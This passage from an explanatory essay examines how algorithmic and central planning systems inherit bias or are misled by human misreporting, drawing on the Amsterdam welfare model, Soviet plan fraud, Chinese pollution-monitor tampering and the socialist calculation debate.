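The researchers built two models that predicted whether an applicant would get and accept a job if interviewed. The standard model selected the applicants with the highest predicted chance, while the exploring model added a bonus for uncertainty. For example, one applicant might have a 30% predicted chance of being hired, give or take 2 points, and another 27%, give or take 10 points. The standard model would select the first applicant, but the exploring model would select the second, because the top of the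 second applicant's range is 37% and the top of the first's is 32%. The outcome of each interview goes into the training data, so the bonus for similar applicants shrinks as the model learns about them.

| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic interviewees | Interviews leading to a hire |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

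Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants. Their share of the standard model's selections was less than a third of that, while their share of the exploring model's selections was nearly double it. Neither model had a diversity target. The exploring model chose more Black and Hispanic applicants because the company had seen few people like them and predictions about them were less certain. It chose more of them than the recruiters had, even without information on race, ethnicity and gender.

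The hiring rates for the models are estimates, since many of the applicants they selected were never interviewed. Li and colleagues estimated the rates by giving more weight to interviewed applicants who resembled those the models would have picked. This works if recruiters had no important information beyond what the researchers could see, which is fairly plausible because recruiters never met the applicants and generally did not see cover letters. The company also assigned applications to recruiters at random, so the researchers could check this assumption. Applicants who got past strict recruiters did no better than those who got past lenient ones, so the strict recruiters do not seem to have spotted anything missing from the data.

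The exploring model produced about five fewer hires per hundred interviews than the standard model, though it still did far better than the recruiters. A more basic limitation is that both models treated a hire as success, and the company's own interviewers decided whom to hire. If those interviewers undervalued some applicants, both models would learn to undervalue them too. Performance ratings and promotions would have been a more independent test, but the researchers had them for only a small number of employees, and the results were encouraging but noisy.

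### Amsterdam's attempt to remove bias

Amsterdam has tried harder than most public bodies to stop a model from inheriting bias. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would decide which welfare applications to investigate. Caseworkers already did this, but more than half of their investigations found no evidence of wrongdoing. An investigation can involve bank statements and unannounced home visits, so the city wanted to carry out fewer and find wrongdoing in a larger share of them. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), reported with several news organisations, puts the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

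Much of the design was careful. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefit claims, and excluded gender, nationality and age. It was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how each fact affects the score. The city also consulted a council that represents benefit recipients and dropped some variables in response. The council still wanted the project stopped, pointing out that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

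The training target was less satisfactory. The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations that its own staff had labelled as "investigation-worthy" or not. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* notes that the city admitted this judgement was subjective. More than half of the training cases were labelled investigation-worthy, whereas the existing process flagged only about 7% of people.

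The city also had to decide what fairness meant. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the first version of the model:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of the group that it flagged wrongly | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share of its flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model wrongly flagged a larger share of people without Dutch nationality than of Dutch people, but its flags were more often wrong when the person was Dutch. When the recorded rate of problems differs between groups, making a model fairer by one of these measures generally makes it less fair by the other. Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of each group wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

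On that measure, the first model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men more often than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. So although the model was trained on the city's records, it did not reproduce the pattern of the caseworkers it was supposed to replace. Selective labels may partly explain this, since the model learned only from people the city had already decided to investigate.

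To correct the bias, the team gave non-Western applicants' past cases less weight in training if they contained significant errors and more weight if they contained no errors. It did the reverse for Western applicants. In tests, this nearly eliminated the gap in wrongful flags by nationality but widened the gap between parents and other applicants. The model also seemed about 20% more accurate than caseworkers. According to *Researchworthiness*, Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

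The advantage disappeared in a live pilot in 2023. The city ran nearly 1,600 applications through the model, which flagged more people than the caseworkers had and was no better at finding problems. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than people of other nationalities. Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra flags to a threshold that was too low, probably because problem cases were so common in the training data. The threshold would have been easy to raise, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance in a pilot of this size.

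The project's manager wanted about another year to test and refine the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later said that it would have been very hard to justify given the bias it had shown. Caseworkers took over again, although the city's tests had found them biased too.

In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* (2026), the researcher Hilde Weerts argues that preventing discrimination means dealing with its causes instead of adding "some optimization on top". Amsterdam's experience is decent evidence for her view, because reweighting changed how much each past judgement counted but could not make those judgements more accurate or add cases that nobody had investigated.

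### Who controls the recorded outcome

The four systems differ in how much control the institution had over the outcome that the model predicted. Amsterdam's investigators decided which cases counted as worth investigating. The company's interviewers decided who counted as a successful applicant, so the exploring model could change who got an interview but not correct the interviewers' judgments. A New York judge could keep a defendant in jail, but could not decide whether a released defendant turned up in court. The hospital case falls in between, because medical spending depends partly on illness and partly on who gets treated. Replacing spending with a measure closer to illness changed the allocation considerably.

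Someone assessing a proposed model could therefore ask whose decisions could have changed the target's value while the person's real need or behaviour stayed the same. If the agency's own staff could have changed it, a more accurate model will probably reproduce more of their judgement.

Choosing an independent target does not solve the problem of missing outcomes. The most reliable remedy is to choose a small group at random and record what happens to them, as the US tax authority does with its random audits. This also lets the agency test the model fairly on people whom neither the model nor the staff would have picked. How acceptable random selection is depends on who bears the burden. A random interview takes up a few hours of an employer's time. Randomly releasing defendants whom judges consider dangerous could put other people at risk, and a random welfare investigation may mean an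 unannounced visit to someone who has done nothing wrong.

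## Getting truthful reports from those who depend on the plan

Unlike a model built from hospital bills or court records, a system that plans production or divides a budget also needs information that nobody has recorded, such as how much a factory could make next year. Usually only the factory's managers know this, and their answer affects their own targets and pay. Power stations that bid to supply electricity are in a similar position.

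Faster computing cannot correct a false report. Suppose a factory can make 120 gearboxes a month and a truck plant can build 120 trucks, each with one gearbox. If the factory's manager reports a capacity of 100, any competent program will plan for 100 trucks, and the plant will build 20 fewer than it could. If the manager promises 120 gearboxes and delivers 100, the plant will end the month with 20 trucks that can't move. A broken promise may do more damage to an optimised plan than to a less efficient one, because an optimiser leaves no spare stock unless its designers require it.

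### Hidden capacity and invented output

Soviet planners received both kinds of false report. *Forging Success* (Harrison, 2010) describes what managers stood to lose by being honest. According to Joseph Berliner's 1957 study, which drew on interviews with Soviet emigrants, a factory director whose monthly output fell 1% short of the plan lost a bonus usually worth 20 to 50% of basic salary. Promised supplies often failed to arrive, and targets could rise without warning. Directors therefore wanted low targets and something in reserve, which they had to hide because planners would have put it to use. A textile factory near Vladimir met its plan with equipment it was not supposed to have, and a cotton farm in Uzbekistan used undeclared land to make its yields look higher.

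Managers without enough in reserve could report goods that didn't exist. This was so common that Russian had a word for them, *pripiski*, or "add-ons". Harrison studied 59 trials from 1946–47 and 88 Communist Party investigations covering 1943 to 1962. Where the records allow a calculation, the fraud averaged 25% of the plan in the trials and 22% in the investigations. These cases were probably more serious than most. Emigrants generally said that small deceptions were routine and large ones were rare because they were dangerous. Harrison infers that the authorities missed very many small frauds, though the estimate depends on a comparison with surveys of scientific misconduct.

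A computerised planner that compared sellers' accounts with buyers' would not have caught the false reports in Ovruch, a rural district of Ukraine that was short of potatoes in late 1960. The Ukrainian government had agreed to accept certificates for potatoes that farms would ship in the spring. The local procurement office paid the farms 340 roubles a ton for 2,000 tons. By spring the potatoes were gone, so the farms bought them back on paper at the retail price of 700 roubles a ton. Both sets of accounts showed that the farms had sold 2,000 tons and that the office had resold them at the normal margin. The farms had lost 720,000 roubles, and people in eastern Ukraine had no potatoes. Joint schemes of this type involved more than 12 people on average. A program would have been more likely to detect the farms' worsening finances than a mismatch between the accounts.

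A planner might also be able to correct for lies if they are regular enough. The economist Alec Nove proposed a "law of equal cheating": if managers exaggerate by about the same amount every year, the figures overstate output but get its growth right. A model could learn to make a similar correction. But the party investigations show three separate waves of fraud. The largest came in 1960, after the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had promised to match American meat consumption and regional officials had made impossible pledges. The evidence is limited, with fewer than five cases a year on average, but it suggests that a fixed correction would be least reliable when targets were most ambitious.

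### The expectation of rescue

Organisations have less reason to be truthful about their costs if they expect someone else to pay when the money runs out. The economist János Kornai called this a soft budget constraint. In *The Soft Budget Constraint* (1986), he explains that it gets softer as an organisation becomes more confident that outside help, typically from the state, will cover its overspending.

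For example, a clinic wants to open a service that will cost 100 but tells the planner it will cost 80 to get it approved. The lie is expensive if the clinic has to pay the missing 20 itself, but its expected cost to the clinic is only 2 if there is a 90% chance that the planner will pay. In a later study with the same title, Kornai (2014) adds that the problem develops once organisations have come to expect rescue, and that a single rescue isn't enough to create it. He describes the problem in capitalist economies as well as socialist ones.

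Whether an algorithm would be stricter than an official depends on why authorities rescue organisations. Kornai attributed rescues to paternalism, meaning that officials felt too close to the firms below them to let them fail. *The Soft Budget Constraint at 40* argues that there are stronger reasons. If paternalism were the whole explanation, a program might well be firmer than an official. But suppose an optimiser's objective is to minimise the number of untreated patients this month. When a clinic runs out of money halfway through a course of treatment, paying the bill may be the cheapest way to get its patients treated. The optimiser would then pay every time, and clinics would soon come to expect it.

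*Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, Maskin and Roland, 2003) compares this problem with other problems of commitment over time. An authority wants clinics to believe that it will refuse them extra money, but when they ask, it would rather pay. Designers can build the refusal into the system as a constraint, but only if the authority is willing to keep it there while patients go untreated.

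### A bonus that makes honesty pay

Soviet planners also tried to remove enterprises' reason for lying about capacity. Starting in 1971, they let each enterprise choose its own target and made its bonus depend on the choice. Weitzman set out the mathematics in *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976).

The planner first names a provisional figure, F, and a basic bonus for meeting it. The manager then proposes a target, P, and later produces an amount, Y. The bonus rises by β for each unit that the manager proposes above the planner's figure. It also rises by α for each unit produced above the proposal, and falls by γ for each unit short of it. The change in the bonus is therefore

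β(P − F) + α(Y − P) if output reaches the proposal, and

β(P − F) − γ(P − Y) if it falls short.

Let α = 1, β = 2 and γ = 3. The planner's figure is 100, but the manager knows the factory can make 120 and intends to do so.

| Manager's proposal | Reward for the proposal | Adjustment for actual output | Total extra bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | +20 | 20 |
| 110 | +20 | +10 | 30 |
| 120 | +40 | 0 | 40 |
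| 130 | +60 | −30 | 30 |

A manager who can produce 120 units earns the most by promising 120. Up to that point, promising one more unit adds 2 to the bonus but loses the reward of 1 for producing that unit unpromised. Beyond 120, each extra unit promised still adds 2 but brings a penalty of 3 for falling short. Truthful promises earn the most whenever α, the reward for an unpromised unit, is less than β, the reward for a promised one, and β is less than γ, the penalty for a missing one. The published Soviet rules set α at least 30% below β, and γ at least 30% above it.

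Few managers know exactly what they will produce. Weitzman showed that a manager who wants the highest expected bonus will choose a target with this probability of success:

(γ − β) / (γ − α).

With the numbers above, the probability is one-half. If output is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 140, the manager will propose 120. Raising γ to 5 increases the probability to three-quarters, and the proposal drops to 110. The planner can therefore decide how cautious the promises should be, which is very useful to anyone computing a plan from them. For a part that many other factories need, the planner would want a high γ and a promise that the factory will probably keep. (Managers who dislike risk will be more cautious than the formula implies.)

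Weitzman called the scheme "a clever innovation" but wanted to see how it worked in practice. There were already reports of enterprises struggling to understand it and of planners unsure how strictly to apply it when something unforeseen happened.

### When a good year raises the next target

The calculation above covers only one year. The honest manager earned 40 extra because the planner's figure was 20 units too low. If the planner learns from this and sets next year's figure at 120, a manager who again proposes and produces 120 will earn nothing extra. That is 40 less than the manager would have earned under the old figure, which cancels this year's gain.

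Over a longer period the effect is even larger. If the planner's figure stays at 100 for five years, an honest manager earns 200 extra. If each year's figure equals the previous year's output, the most the manager can earn is 40. Producing 120 every year earns that 40, but so does producing 100 for four years and 120 in the fifth, which takes less effort. This is the ratchet effect, the loss of effort that follows when good results this year raise next year's target.

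Weitzman left the ratchet out of the formal model but acknowledged that the reform had not removed it. The reform was supposed to weaken it by fixing the figures and bonus rates at the start of each five-year plan, so that a good year would take longer to count against an enterprise. Snowberger (1977), in *The New Soviet Incentive Model*, began the harder two-period analysis, in which planners adjust their figures to past performance and firms respond. The scheme did not work well in practice, and the usual explanation is that planners kept raising targets after good years.

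A modern system could easily make the ratchet worse. Soviet planners needed months to revise a plan, whereas software can revise one every night. If an agency retrains its model each month on the latest output, a factory that does well in March may face a higher target in April. This gives managers a reason to hold back, even though frequent retraining is normally good practice because conditions change. The agency could promise that for, say, three years it won't use new results to set targets. But it would have to keep that promise even while its own data showed that some targets were far too low.

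### What the truth costs

The revelation principle, a standard result in economics, seems to offer a general solution. People may respond to a set of rules in whatever way suits them best, including by lying, but for any such set there is another that leads to the same results and gives nobody a reason to lie. The new system asks people for the truth and then does for them whatever they would have done for themselves under the old rules. If a lie would have served them best under those rules, the new system already acts as though they had told it, so they gain nothing by lying themselves.

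Under this principle, the planner may still have to pay for a truthful report. Suppose a planner wants a factory to fill an order worth 120. The factory's cost is either 50 or 80, with equal probability, and only the manager knows which. If the planner offers to pay whatever cost the manager reports, the manager will say 80 in either case. The planner can remove the reason to lie by paying 80 whatever the manager says. A low-cost factory then receives 30 more than its cost, which economists call an information rent, and the planner gains 40 in either case.

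The planner could instead offer 50 and accept that a high-cost factory will refuse. This gains 70 half the time, or 35 on average, so paying 80 is better. But if the order is worth only 100, paying 80 gains 20 and offering 50 gains 25 on average. The planner then does better to offer 50, and half the time the order goes unfilled even though it is worth more than it would cost to fill. Because only the manager knows the factory's cost, the planner either pays a low-cost factory more than its cost or loses the output of a high-cost one.

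A better computer can find the cheapest way to pay factories for truthful reports, but it can't reduce that payment to zero. The revelation principle also assumes that the planner will use the reports only as promised, and the ratchet effect arises when planners break that promise. Automatic measurement is so attractive because a planner who can observe a factory's costs directly doesn't have to pay for the truth about them.

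### Taking the report out of officials' hands

China's central government judged local officials partly on air quality, but until about 2012 local environmental offices collected the readings. They could leave out the most polluted hours or report a lower number. *Effortless Perfection* (Ghanem and Zhang, 2013) found that about half of cities reported suspicious figures between 2001 and 2010, with an unnatural break at the pollution level that defined a "blue-sky day".

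Between 2012 and 2014 the government automated the stations, so that readings went to the centre in real time. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020) compared the levels of PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) reported by 654 stations in 123 cities just before and just after the day each city switched. The instruments for measuring PM10 stayed the same, so new equipment could not explain a sudden change.

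Reported PM10 jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre when monitoring was automated, and it stayed high. The average after automation was 99.5, so the earlier reports had left out roughly a third of the pollution. Satellite measurements showed no such jump, which means that only the reports had changed. A summary by the American Economic Association, *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022), puts the jump at 28.2 micrograms, or about 30%, based on estimates for individual cities. The jump was statistically significant in 33 of the 74 cities that could be examined separately, and it tended to be larger in poorer and more polluted places. Online searches for face masks and air filters also rose after automation, so the false figures had probably led people to protect themselves less than they wanted to.

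Automation clearly stopped much false reporting, but officials' careers still depended on the readings. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Automated Monitoring on Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets*, used satellite data to see where the air actually got cleaner. After automation, pollution within 3 km of a monitor was 3.2% lower than in unmonitored areas, although the two had followed similar trends before. This gap was larger in cities that had previously manipulated their data. The fall across whole cities was small and not statistically significant. The researchers also found 121 official documents from 72 cities that described measures specifically for the areas around monitors, such as traffic restrictions and dust control. This is Goodhart's law without any false readings, because the monitors could measure the air around them accurately while becoming a worse guide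 to the air in the rest of the city.

*Informed Enforcement*, by Axbard and Deng, had more favourable results. Monitoring led officials to take more action against polluting firms and to target it better, and it reduced total pollution. The effects were stronger where officials had less scope to manipulate the data. The two studies may conflict less than they appear to, because Axbard and Deng estimated a fall of only 0.42 to 0.86 micrograms per cubic metre in fine particles, which another study could easily fail to detect. Both studies also found that officials with more to gain from good results responded more, and the same ambition seems to have led to some real enforcement and some selective cleaning.

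Some officials still tampered with the automated stations. They sprayed water near sensors, and in Xi'an they stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers. So in 2016 the central government transferred operation of the stations from cities to six private firms. It chose and paid the firms itself, and spread each firm's work over several provinces to make close ties with local officials less likely.

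*Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) found that cities got round this by becoming their monitors' customers. After the reform, the probability that a city signed a contract for other services with the firm running its stations in any quarter rose by 16.6 percentage points, compared with a starting level of 12.5%. Once a city had signed one, its reported pollution fell by 3.3 to 5%, while satellite readings did not change significantly. Contracts rose only in cities whose party secretary was 57 or younger, and so still eligible for promotion. Cities with these contracts also took less action against polluters near the monitors than against those further away.

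The evidence for the rise in contracts is stronger than the evidence for what followed, because the reform took effect everywhere at once, while each city chose when to sign a contract. Still, the station and satellite readings moved together before the contracts and diverged immediately afterwards, and it is hard to think of an innocent explanation. A rough calculation for cities with higher initial pollution suggests that the contracts cancelled between 65% and 130% of the improvement that real-time monitoring normally brought. At the upper end, these cities would have been slightly worse off than without real-time monitoring.

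The researchers could detect all this because satellites gave them a second measure that local officials did not control. Yang and colleagues recommend that the government use satellite data and mobile monitors alongside the fixed stations when it evaluates cities. That would make cheating harder, but it would also give officials a reason to look for weaknesses in the new measures. An authority that relies on automatic sensors should keep at least one independent measure that affects nobody's pay or promotion, and should find out who else pays the people who maintain the sensors.

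### When people know the formula

Misreporting can also become easier when officials learn how a system calculates its scores. In the 1990s Colombia began using a census of poor households to give each one a poverty score, which determined its eligibility for various welfare benefits. The number of households at each score should vary smoothly, since there is no reason for true poverty to change abruptly at an administrative limit. Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, found that it did at first, but that a sharp break appeared exactly at the eligibility threshold at the time when local officials received the formula.

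The break was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, which suggests that politicians were using benefits to win votes. Some local politicians had timed the household interviews around elections even before officials had the formula. The break is unlikely to be due to chance, given its timing and position, but it doesn't show which households got benefits improperly, and some of them may have been in real need despite their scores.

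This complicates the argument that authorities should publish their objectives and rules so that people can challenge them. A Colombian family would struggle to dispute its score without knowing how officials had calculated it, but officials learned from the same information which answers to change. One option is to keep the rules secret, as the US tax authority does with its audit rules.

Another option is to design the formula on the assumption that people will know it. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight tried this in Kenya (*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, 2020). About 27% of Kenyan adults had an outstanding loan from a digital lender at the time, and such lenders often judge applicants by how they use their phones. The researchers gave 1,557 people an app that recorded their phone use and calculated a cash payment from it. They estimated how hard it was for people to change each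 kind of behaviour, built scoring rules that took this into account, and compared them with rules from ordinary machine learning.

It matters how hard each measure is to manipulate. Suppose that, in past data, the number of texts a person sends is the best predictor of income, and the number of different people who call them is slightly worse. An ordinary model will rely mainly on texts. But once people know this, anyone can send 50 extra texts in an evening, whereas persuading 50 new people to call is much harder. The number of callers will then probably be the better predictor. In the experiment, the rules that accounted for manipulation outperformed the ordinary ones.

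The method depends on good estimates of what manipulation costs. These are easier to get for phone users competing for small payments than for a city government that can offer contracts to its own monitor. The method also deals only with people who change their behaviour, so better weights would have offered little protection if a Colombian official could alter a household's answers after the interview.

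## Handling knowledge that no database holds

A nurse who wants to tell the planner everything may still be unable to, because the nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse without knowing which signs prompted that feeling. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* quotes the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi on this kind of knowledge: "we can know more than we can tell". Economists call it tacit knowledge, and paying people a bonus for honest reports will not get it into a database.

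One question in the socialist calculation debate is whether a planner can manage without knowledge that no database holds. The debate began in 1920 as a dispute about whole economies, and AI has revived it. Its arguments also apply, on a smaller scale, to any agency that allocates resources from the centre.

### Prices for things nobody sells

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises started this debate with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920). He imagined a state that owns every mine, factory and machine but lets people swap consumer goods. If people traded one cigar for five cigarettes, planners could tell roughly how much they valued one against the other. But nobody would buy or sell the mines, factories or machines, so they would have no prices.

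Mises thought this would leave planners unable to choose sensibly between ways of producing things, and gave the example of a new railway. Suppose one route needs 10,000 tons of steel and 2 million hours of labour, while another needs 6,000 tons and 3 million hours. If steel costs 500 a ton and labour 10 an hour, the first route costs 25 million and the second 33 million. If steel costs 3,000 a ton, the first costs 50 million and the second 48 million. The better route depends on what else people could do with the steel, and a planner without prices has only the amounts of steel and labour each route needs.

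Some socialists proposed counting everything in hours of labour instead. Mises objected with an example of two products that each take ten hours to make, including the time spent producing their raw material. One uses two units of the material and the other uses one. Labour accounting gives both products the same value, although the first uses twice as much of the scarce material.

He allowed two exceptions. In an economy where nothing ever changed, planners could keep doing what had worked before. And a publicly owned business inside a market economy could still calculate, because it would buy coal and hire workers at prices set by other people's trading. A hospital or tax authority today is in much the same position, so there is good reason not to apply the argument to it without qualification.

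The essay first appeared in English in 1935 in *Collectivist Economic Planning*, a volume by Pierson, Mises and colleagues that Friedrich Hayek edited, and a reply came the next year.

### Lange's planning board

The Polish economist Oskar Lange accepted that planners need prices but denied that they need private owners to get them. In *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (Lange, 1936), a Central Planning Board announces a price for everything and can even start with "prices chosen at random". The managers of state firms treat these prices as fixed, use the cheapest combination of inputs, and expand production until the last unit costs as much to make as it sells for. The Board then raises the price of anything in short supply and lowers the price of anything left over.

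Suppose the Board sets steel at 500 a ton. Factories ask for 120,000 tons but the mills offer only 100,000, so the Board tries 550. Factories now ask for 108,000 tons and the mills offer 104,000. At about 562 both figures reach 105,000 and the Board can stop, having found the price without knowing how any factory uses steel.

Many economists found this convincing. *The Socialist Calculation Debate* (Boettke, Candela and Truitt, 2024) quotes the American socialist Robert Heilbroner, who recalled that in his student days people felt Lange had "decisively won the argument". In 1990 Heilbroner said that Mises had been right after all.

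Mises had considered a similar arrangement in the 1920 essay, in which a state coal syndicate sells to a state iron syndicate. He insisted that no real price could form unless each syndicate owned its business. The essay largely asserts this, but a later passage suggests a reason, which is that managers who have nothing of their own at stake have little cause to look for improvements. He also took the socialists' new interest in competition as an admission of defeat, according to *Oskar Lange and the Competitive Solution* (2014). Hayek's objection was more practical. As Jacek Kochanowicz puts it in an introduction to the 1990 edition of Mises, the Board would need an army of controllers to check that managers had really chosen the cheapest method. (Managers who gain by misreporting make this harder still.)

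Nearly 30 years later, Lange wrote that a computer had made the procedure unnecessary. Economists had long been able to describe a balanced set of prices with a large system of equations, but critics had said nobody could solve it. "So what's the trouble?" Lange asked, saying a computer would solve it in less than a second. He now described the market as an old-fashioned computing device, slow and prone to cycles.

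The essay is more cautious than that remark suggests. Lange admitted that in 1936 he had assumed, without checking, that the Board's trial and error would converge. He also thought some economic processes were too complex for any computer, and expected consumer goods to still be sold through markets. He saw computers as most useful for long-term investment, where today's prices are a poor guide. There, planners could calculate shadow prices, the values an optimiser computes along with its plan.

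### The man on the spot

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that getting the relevant information is harder for a planner than solving the equations. Nobody has all of it, and the pieces that different people hold often contradict one another. If a planner did have it all, Hayek wrote, the remaining problem would be "purely one of logic".

Hayek granted that a panel of experts might be the best place to keep scientific knowledge. He was concerned with knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a machine that stands idle on some days or a ship with room for more cargo. People often learn these things by doing a job for years. Statistics leave them out because statisticians have to treat many items as identical even though they differ in location and quality. A table might list 500 delivery vans and omit that 20 of them struggle on hills.

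He concluded that the "man on the spot" should make the decisions that depend on such facts. That person also needs some information about the rest of the economy, and prices supply that information in a very compressed form. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and thousands of manufacturers use less of it. They don't need to know whether the price rose because a mine closed or because someone found a new use for tin.

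Some of this knowledge is easy to put into words. A ship's captain can say that the hold is half empty, but that fact is useful for only a few days and the planner doesn't know to ask. Other local knowledge, like the nurse's, is tacit, and the planner couldn't get it even by asking every morning.

### Three different obstacles

These texts contain three separate claims about what stops a planner:

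- The sums are too large for anyone to do in time.
- The planner cannot gather the data.
- The data do not exist until people trade and try things out.

People on both sides often confuse different objections to central planning. Heilbroner remembered Mises as saying that a planning board could never gather enough information. The economist Duncan Foley understood Mises to mean that no planning mechanism could find millions of prices, so he thought electronic computers could provide an answer. Boettke and colleagues discuss both readings and give a third. On this reading, without private ownership of machines and materials there is no market for them, and so no prices that reflect how scarce they are. Without those prices, nobody can tell which feasible projects are worth doing. The planner cannot gather these prices because the trading that would produce them never takes place.

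A faster computer helps only with calculation. Sensors and language models may help gather information, but none of these will retrieve a price from a sale that never happened.

### A model of moving knowledge to the centre

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig work out who should control a business if AI can gather what local people know. Their model has a headquarters and two managers, who might run two cafés in a chain. Each café has premises and ovens, and its manager knows the local tastes and suppliers. The ovens are useless to anyone without that knowledge.

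The parties first agree who will own the ovens. Everyone then puts in effort that no contract can specify, such as finding out what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally they divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it would add across every order in which the parties could join the business one at a time. A manager's reward for learning therefore depends partly on what the learning would be worth if talks with headquarters broke down.

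The outcome depends mostly on two numbers. The coordination gain, λ, is how many times more valuable a manager's effort becomes when headquarters runs both cafés together. Local autonomy, α, is the fraction of its value that the effort keeps when the manager works without headquarters.

Suppose an extra hour spent learning about customers adds 60 when a manager and headquarters run that manager's café together. If α is 0.2, the hour adds 12 when the manager is alone. The Shapley value gives the 60 a weight of one-sixth and the 12 a weight of one-half. The remaining third goes to what the hour adds when all three parties work together. That amount is the same whoever owns the ovens, so it does not affect the comparison.

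A manager who owns the café gets 60/6 + 12/2 = 16 for the hour. If headquarters owns it, a manager working alone has no ovens and earns nothing, so the 12/2 term disappears. The 60/6 term then depends on whether the knowledge can be transferred.

If only the manager can hold this knowledge, headquarters cannot run the other café without that café's manager, and working with one manager brings no coordination gain. The manager then gets 60/6 = 10 instead of 16, and headquarters has no more reason to invest than before. Local ownership is therefore better, which is the paper's version of Hayek's argument.

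Now suppose AI turns what the managers know into data that headquarters can own along with the ovens. With λ at 1.3, the hour adds 78 when headquarters runs both cafés, and the manager gets 78/6 = 13. That is still less than 16. With λ at 2, the manager gets 120/6 = 20, which is more. The break-even point is

λ = 1 + 3α,

or 1.6 in this example. Headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns everything, so above 1.6 everybody tries harder and central ownership is sure to be better. Below 1.6 it may still be better, if the effort of headquarters matters enough.

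Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add the limits of attention. Headquarters has N cafés but can process only K of them, and it gets the coordination gain only from those. If the cafés are alike, central ownership is sure to win when

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

For ten cafés, the thresholds are as follows.

| Cafés the centre can process | Threshold for λ if α = 0.2 | Threshold for λ if α = 0.5 |
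|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.22 | 8.06 |
| 5 | 2.49 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 1.56 | 2.01 |
| 10 | 1.24 | 1.61 |

A centre's control is sure to be justified only if the gain from coordination is enormous when it can handle just two cafés, but a modest gain is enough when it can handle all ten. Better AI raises K, so it favours centralisation even if coordination is worth no more than before.

### Who still has a reason to learn

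The authors warn that centralisation may weaken people's reasons to invest in their own skills. Their equations support a narrower claim, that centralisation reduces a manager's reward for learning if the knowledge cannot be transferred, or if it can but the coordination gain is small.

The incentive to learn also falls for managers whose cafés the centre cannot process, even when centralisation is better overall. In an example with ten cafés, the centre can process five, α is 0.2 and λ is 2.5, just over the threshold. Not counting what the hour adds when the whole chain works together, a manager who owns a café gets about 31 for the hour of learning. Under central ownership, the five managers whose cafés the centre can process get about 61 each, and the other five get nothing. The total rises slightly, from 305 to 307, but half the managers lose most of their reason to know their customers.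 In a health service, the clinics with the thinnest records would probably be the ones affected this way.

An agency can therefore change its incentive pattern just by recording what its staff know, without changing its objective or anyone's pay. The harm might not show at first. The model covers only one round, but tastes and suppliers keep changing. If managers stop learning once headquarters has their knowledge, headquarters will gradually come to rely on outdated records.

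The paper's evidence shows that firms can centralise in this way, though it doesn't measure λ or α. In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies had a system that used forecasts of customer traffic to set when each shop mixed dough, baked and handed out free samples. Debbi Fields, a co-founder, said the manager's responsibility was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central staff chose what each store stocked. The four largest US retailers' share of sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%.

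Those trends began long before today's AI and have other possible causes. None of the figures shows whether shop managers came to know less about their customers. Both companies also bought flour, rented shops and hired staff in ordinary markets, so they never faced the problem Mises described.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give several reasons why decisions could stay local. Models trained on past records handle common cases best, while people still have an advantage in rare ones. Local decisions also have an advantage in turbulent times, and the law may require a human to decide. They expect most of these reasons to weaken as AI improves.

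Goldfarb points out in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on the paper, that much tacit knowledge sits at headquarters. A café franchise's head office knows things about marketing and supply chains that are hard to write down, but it has often put the local routine into a manual. If AI makes the head office's skills available to everyone, a café owner could forecast demand without belonging to a chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can move from head offices to local owners, but still expect centralisation where coordination matters a lot.

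Which effect is larger depends heavily on who has access to good AI, and Goldfarb expects it to spread quickly, as personal computers and the internet did. This reply is strong where people can leave, as a franchisee can by setting up alone once head office is no longer needed. But a benefits office cannot leave its ministry, however capable its software, so inside government the knowledge is more likely to flow to the centre unless the ministry deliberately sends some of it back. Goldfarb also has "quibbles" with the leap from a model of firms to conclusions about Hayek and socialism, which seem fair because the model assumes that everyone knows what the output is worth.

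### The argument since 2023

Martin Sandbu of the Financial Times has made the most prominent recent case for planning. According to *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2026), from INDEP, a network that promotes democratic economic planning, Sandbu thinks AI could serve the kind of planned economy many people wanted in the 20th century, if it fulfils even part of its promise. Prices only summarise what people want and what things cost to make. Sandbu suggests that AI might predict both directly, and better than prices can.

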